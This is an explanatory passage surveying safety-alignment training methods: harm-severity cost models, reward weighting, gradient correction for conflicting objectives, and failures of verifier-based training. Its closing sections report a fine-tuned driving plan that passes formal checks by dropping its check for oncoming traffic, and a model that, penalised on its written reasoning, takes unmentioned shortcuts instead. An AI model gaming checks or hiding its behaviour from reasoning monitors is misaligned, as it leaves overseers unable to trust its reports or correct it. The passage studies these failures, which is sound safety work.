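Neither cost model measures severity directly. Safe RLHF's rankings show which of two answers is worse, but not by how much. Pandit and colleagues use only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", a limitation they acknowledge. A score near 1 means the classifier is confident, so a mild insult that it confidently labels unsafe can be penalized more than an answer that might help someone build a weapon.

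*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) adds three severity levels to a dataset with 19 categories of harm. Minor harm affects individuals briefly, and they can recover without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs a government or professional response. Severe harm has widespread, long-term effects on groups and needs national or international resources. These levels only rank harms, so developers who want penalty weights still have to decide how many minor harms equal a severe one.

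Other methods set the numbers directly. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), GPT-4o rates harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the ratings become weights in the DPO loss. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives up to 1.5 points for safety on harmful prompts and up to 0.5 on merely sensitive ones. It deducts 0.4 for certain faults in how the model looks up its safety rules, so two such faults outweigh the full safety reward on a sensitive prompt.

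A model can learn to rank violations by severity if its training data rank them. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tested whether models could pick the less serious of two violations. The paper's model did best by a wide margin, mainly because its training data included examples with graded severity. The same procedure produced the training and test examples, so the result doesn't show that the model would rank unfamiliar harms correctly.

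### Weights when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets users set the weights for helpfulness and harmlessness directly. Each objective has its own preference pairs and DPO loss, so the method needs no reward model or cost model.

Training on an ordinary weighted sum of losses can make one objective worse at every step. Suppose the helpfulness loss has gradient $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and weight 0.8, and the harmlessness loss has gradient $g_2 = (-1, 1)$ and weight 0.2. The weighted gradient is $g_0 = (0.6, 0.2)$. A small step against it lowers the helpfulness loss by 0.6 per unit of step size but raises the harmlessness loss by 0.4. Chen and colleagues add a correction that favours the neglected objective and is at most $c$ times as long as $g_0$. With $c = 0.5$, the corrected gradient is about $(0.38, 0.42)$,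 and a small step against it lowers the helpfulness loss by 0.38 and the harmlessness loss by 0.05 per unit of step size.

The correction can also go too far and override the user's weights, so the method caps each objective's share of the correction at its weight. If harmlessness has a weight of 20 per cent and the correction would be 30 per cent helpfulness and 70 per cent harmlessness, the cap reduces the harmlessness share to 20 per cent. The ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness is then 60 to 40. The method then scales the correction back to its full length, so the cap has no effect when the correction consists of a single objective, as in the example above.

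In tests on summarisation and safety with three families of language models, Chen and colleagues found consistently better trade-offs than with earlier methods. They prove only that training approaches points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, which is also where ordinary training on that loss stops. The correction changes how training proceeds and may lead to a better stopping point, but the loss weights still determine what is being optimised.

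### Passing the check and missing its purpose

Training on a verifier's verdicts rewards any output the verifier accepts. A supplement to *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* shows a driving plan for a left turn before and after training. In the original plan, the car waited for the green left-turn signal, then for oncoming traffic to clear, and then turned. This plan failed one rule, probably because the signal could change while the car was waiting. In the plan produced after training, the car turned as soon as the signal was green. That plan passed all 15 rules but no longer included a check for oncoming traffic.

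The checker found no violation because, in its model of the junction, oncoming cars appear only when the left-turn signal is not green, so no driver ever runs a red light. According to the supplement, the guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the real system can do. Some of the rules are also weaker than they sound. One requires that the car "eventually" stop when there is a pedestrian, so a car can satisfy it by stopping a kilometre further on, which doesn't protect the pedestrian. A rule whose premise is never true can also hold without protecting anyone.

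A penalty can also teach a model to hide the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), a report on one of its language models, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The penalty depended on what the model wrote, so the model could avoid it by not mentioning the shortcut.

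This failure also makes later checks less reliable, because people and monitoring programs read the reasoning to find out what a model is doing. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise the content of a model's reasoning. By contrast, *Alignment-Weighted DPO* scores the reasoning and the final response separately for harm and uses both scores in training. Its judge could then give a good score to reasoning that merely leaves out the harmful part.
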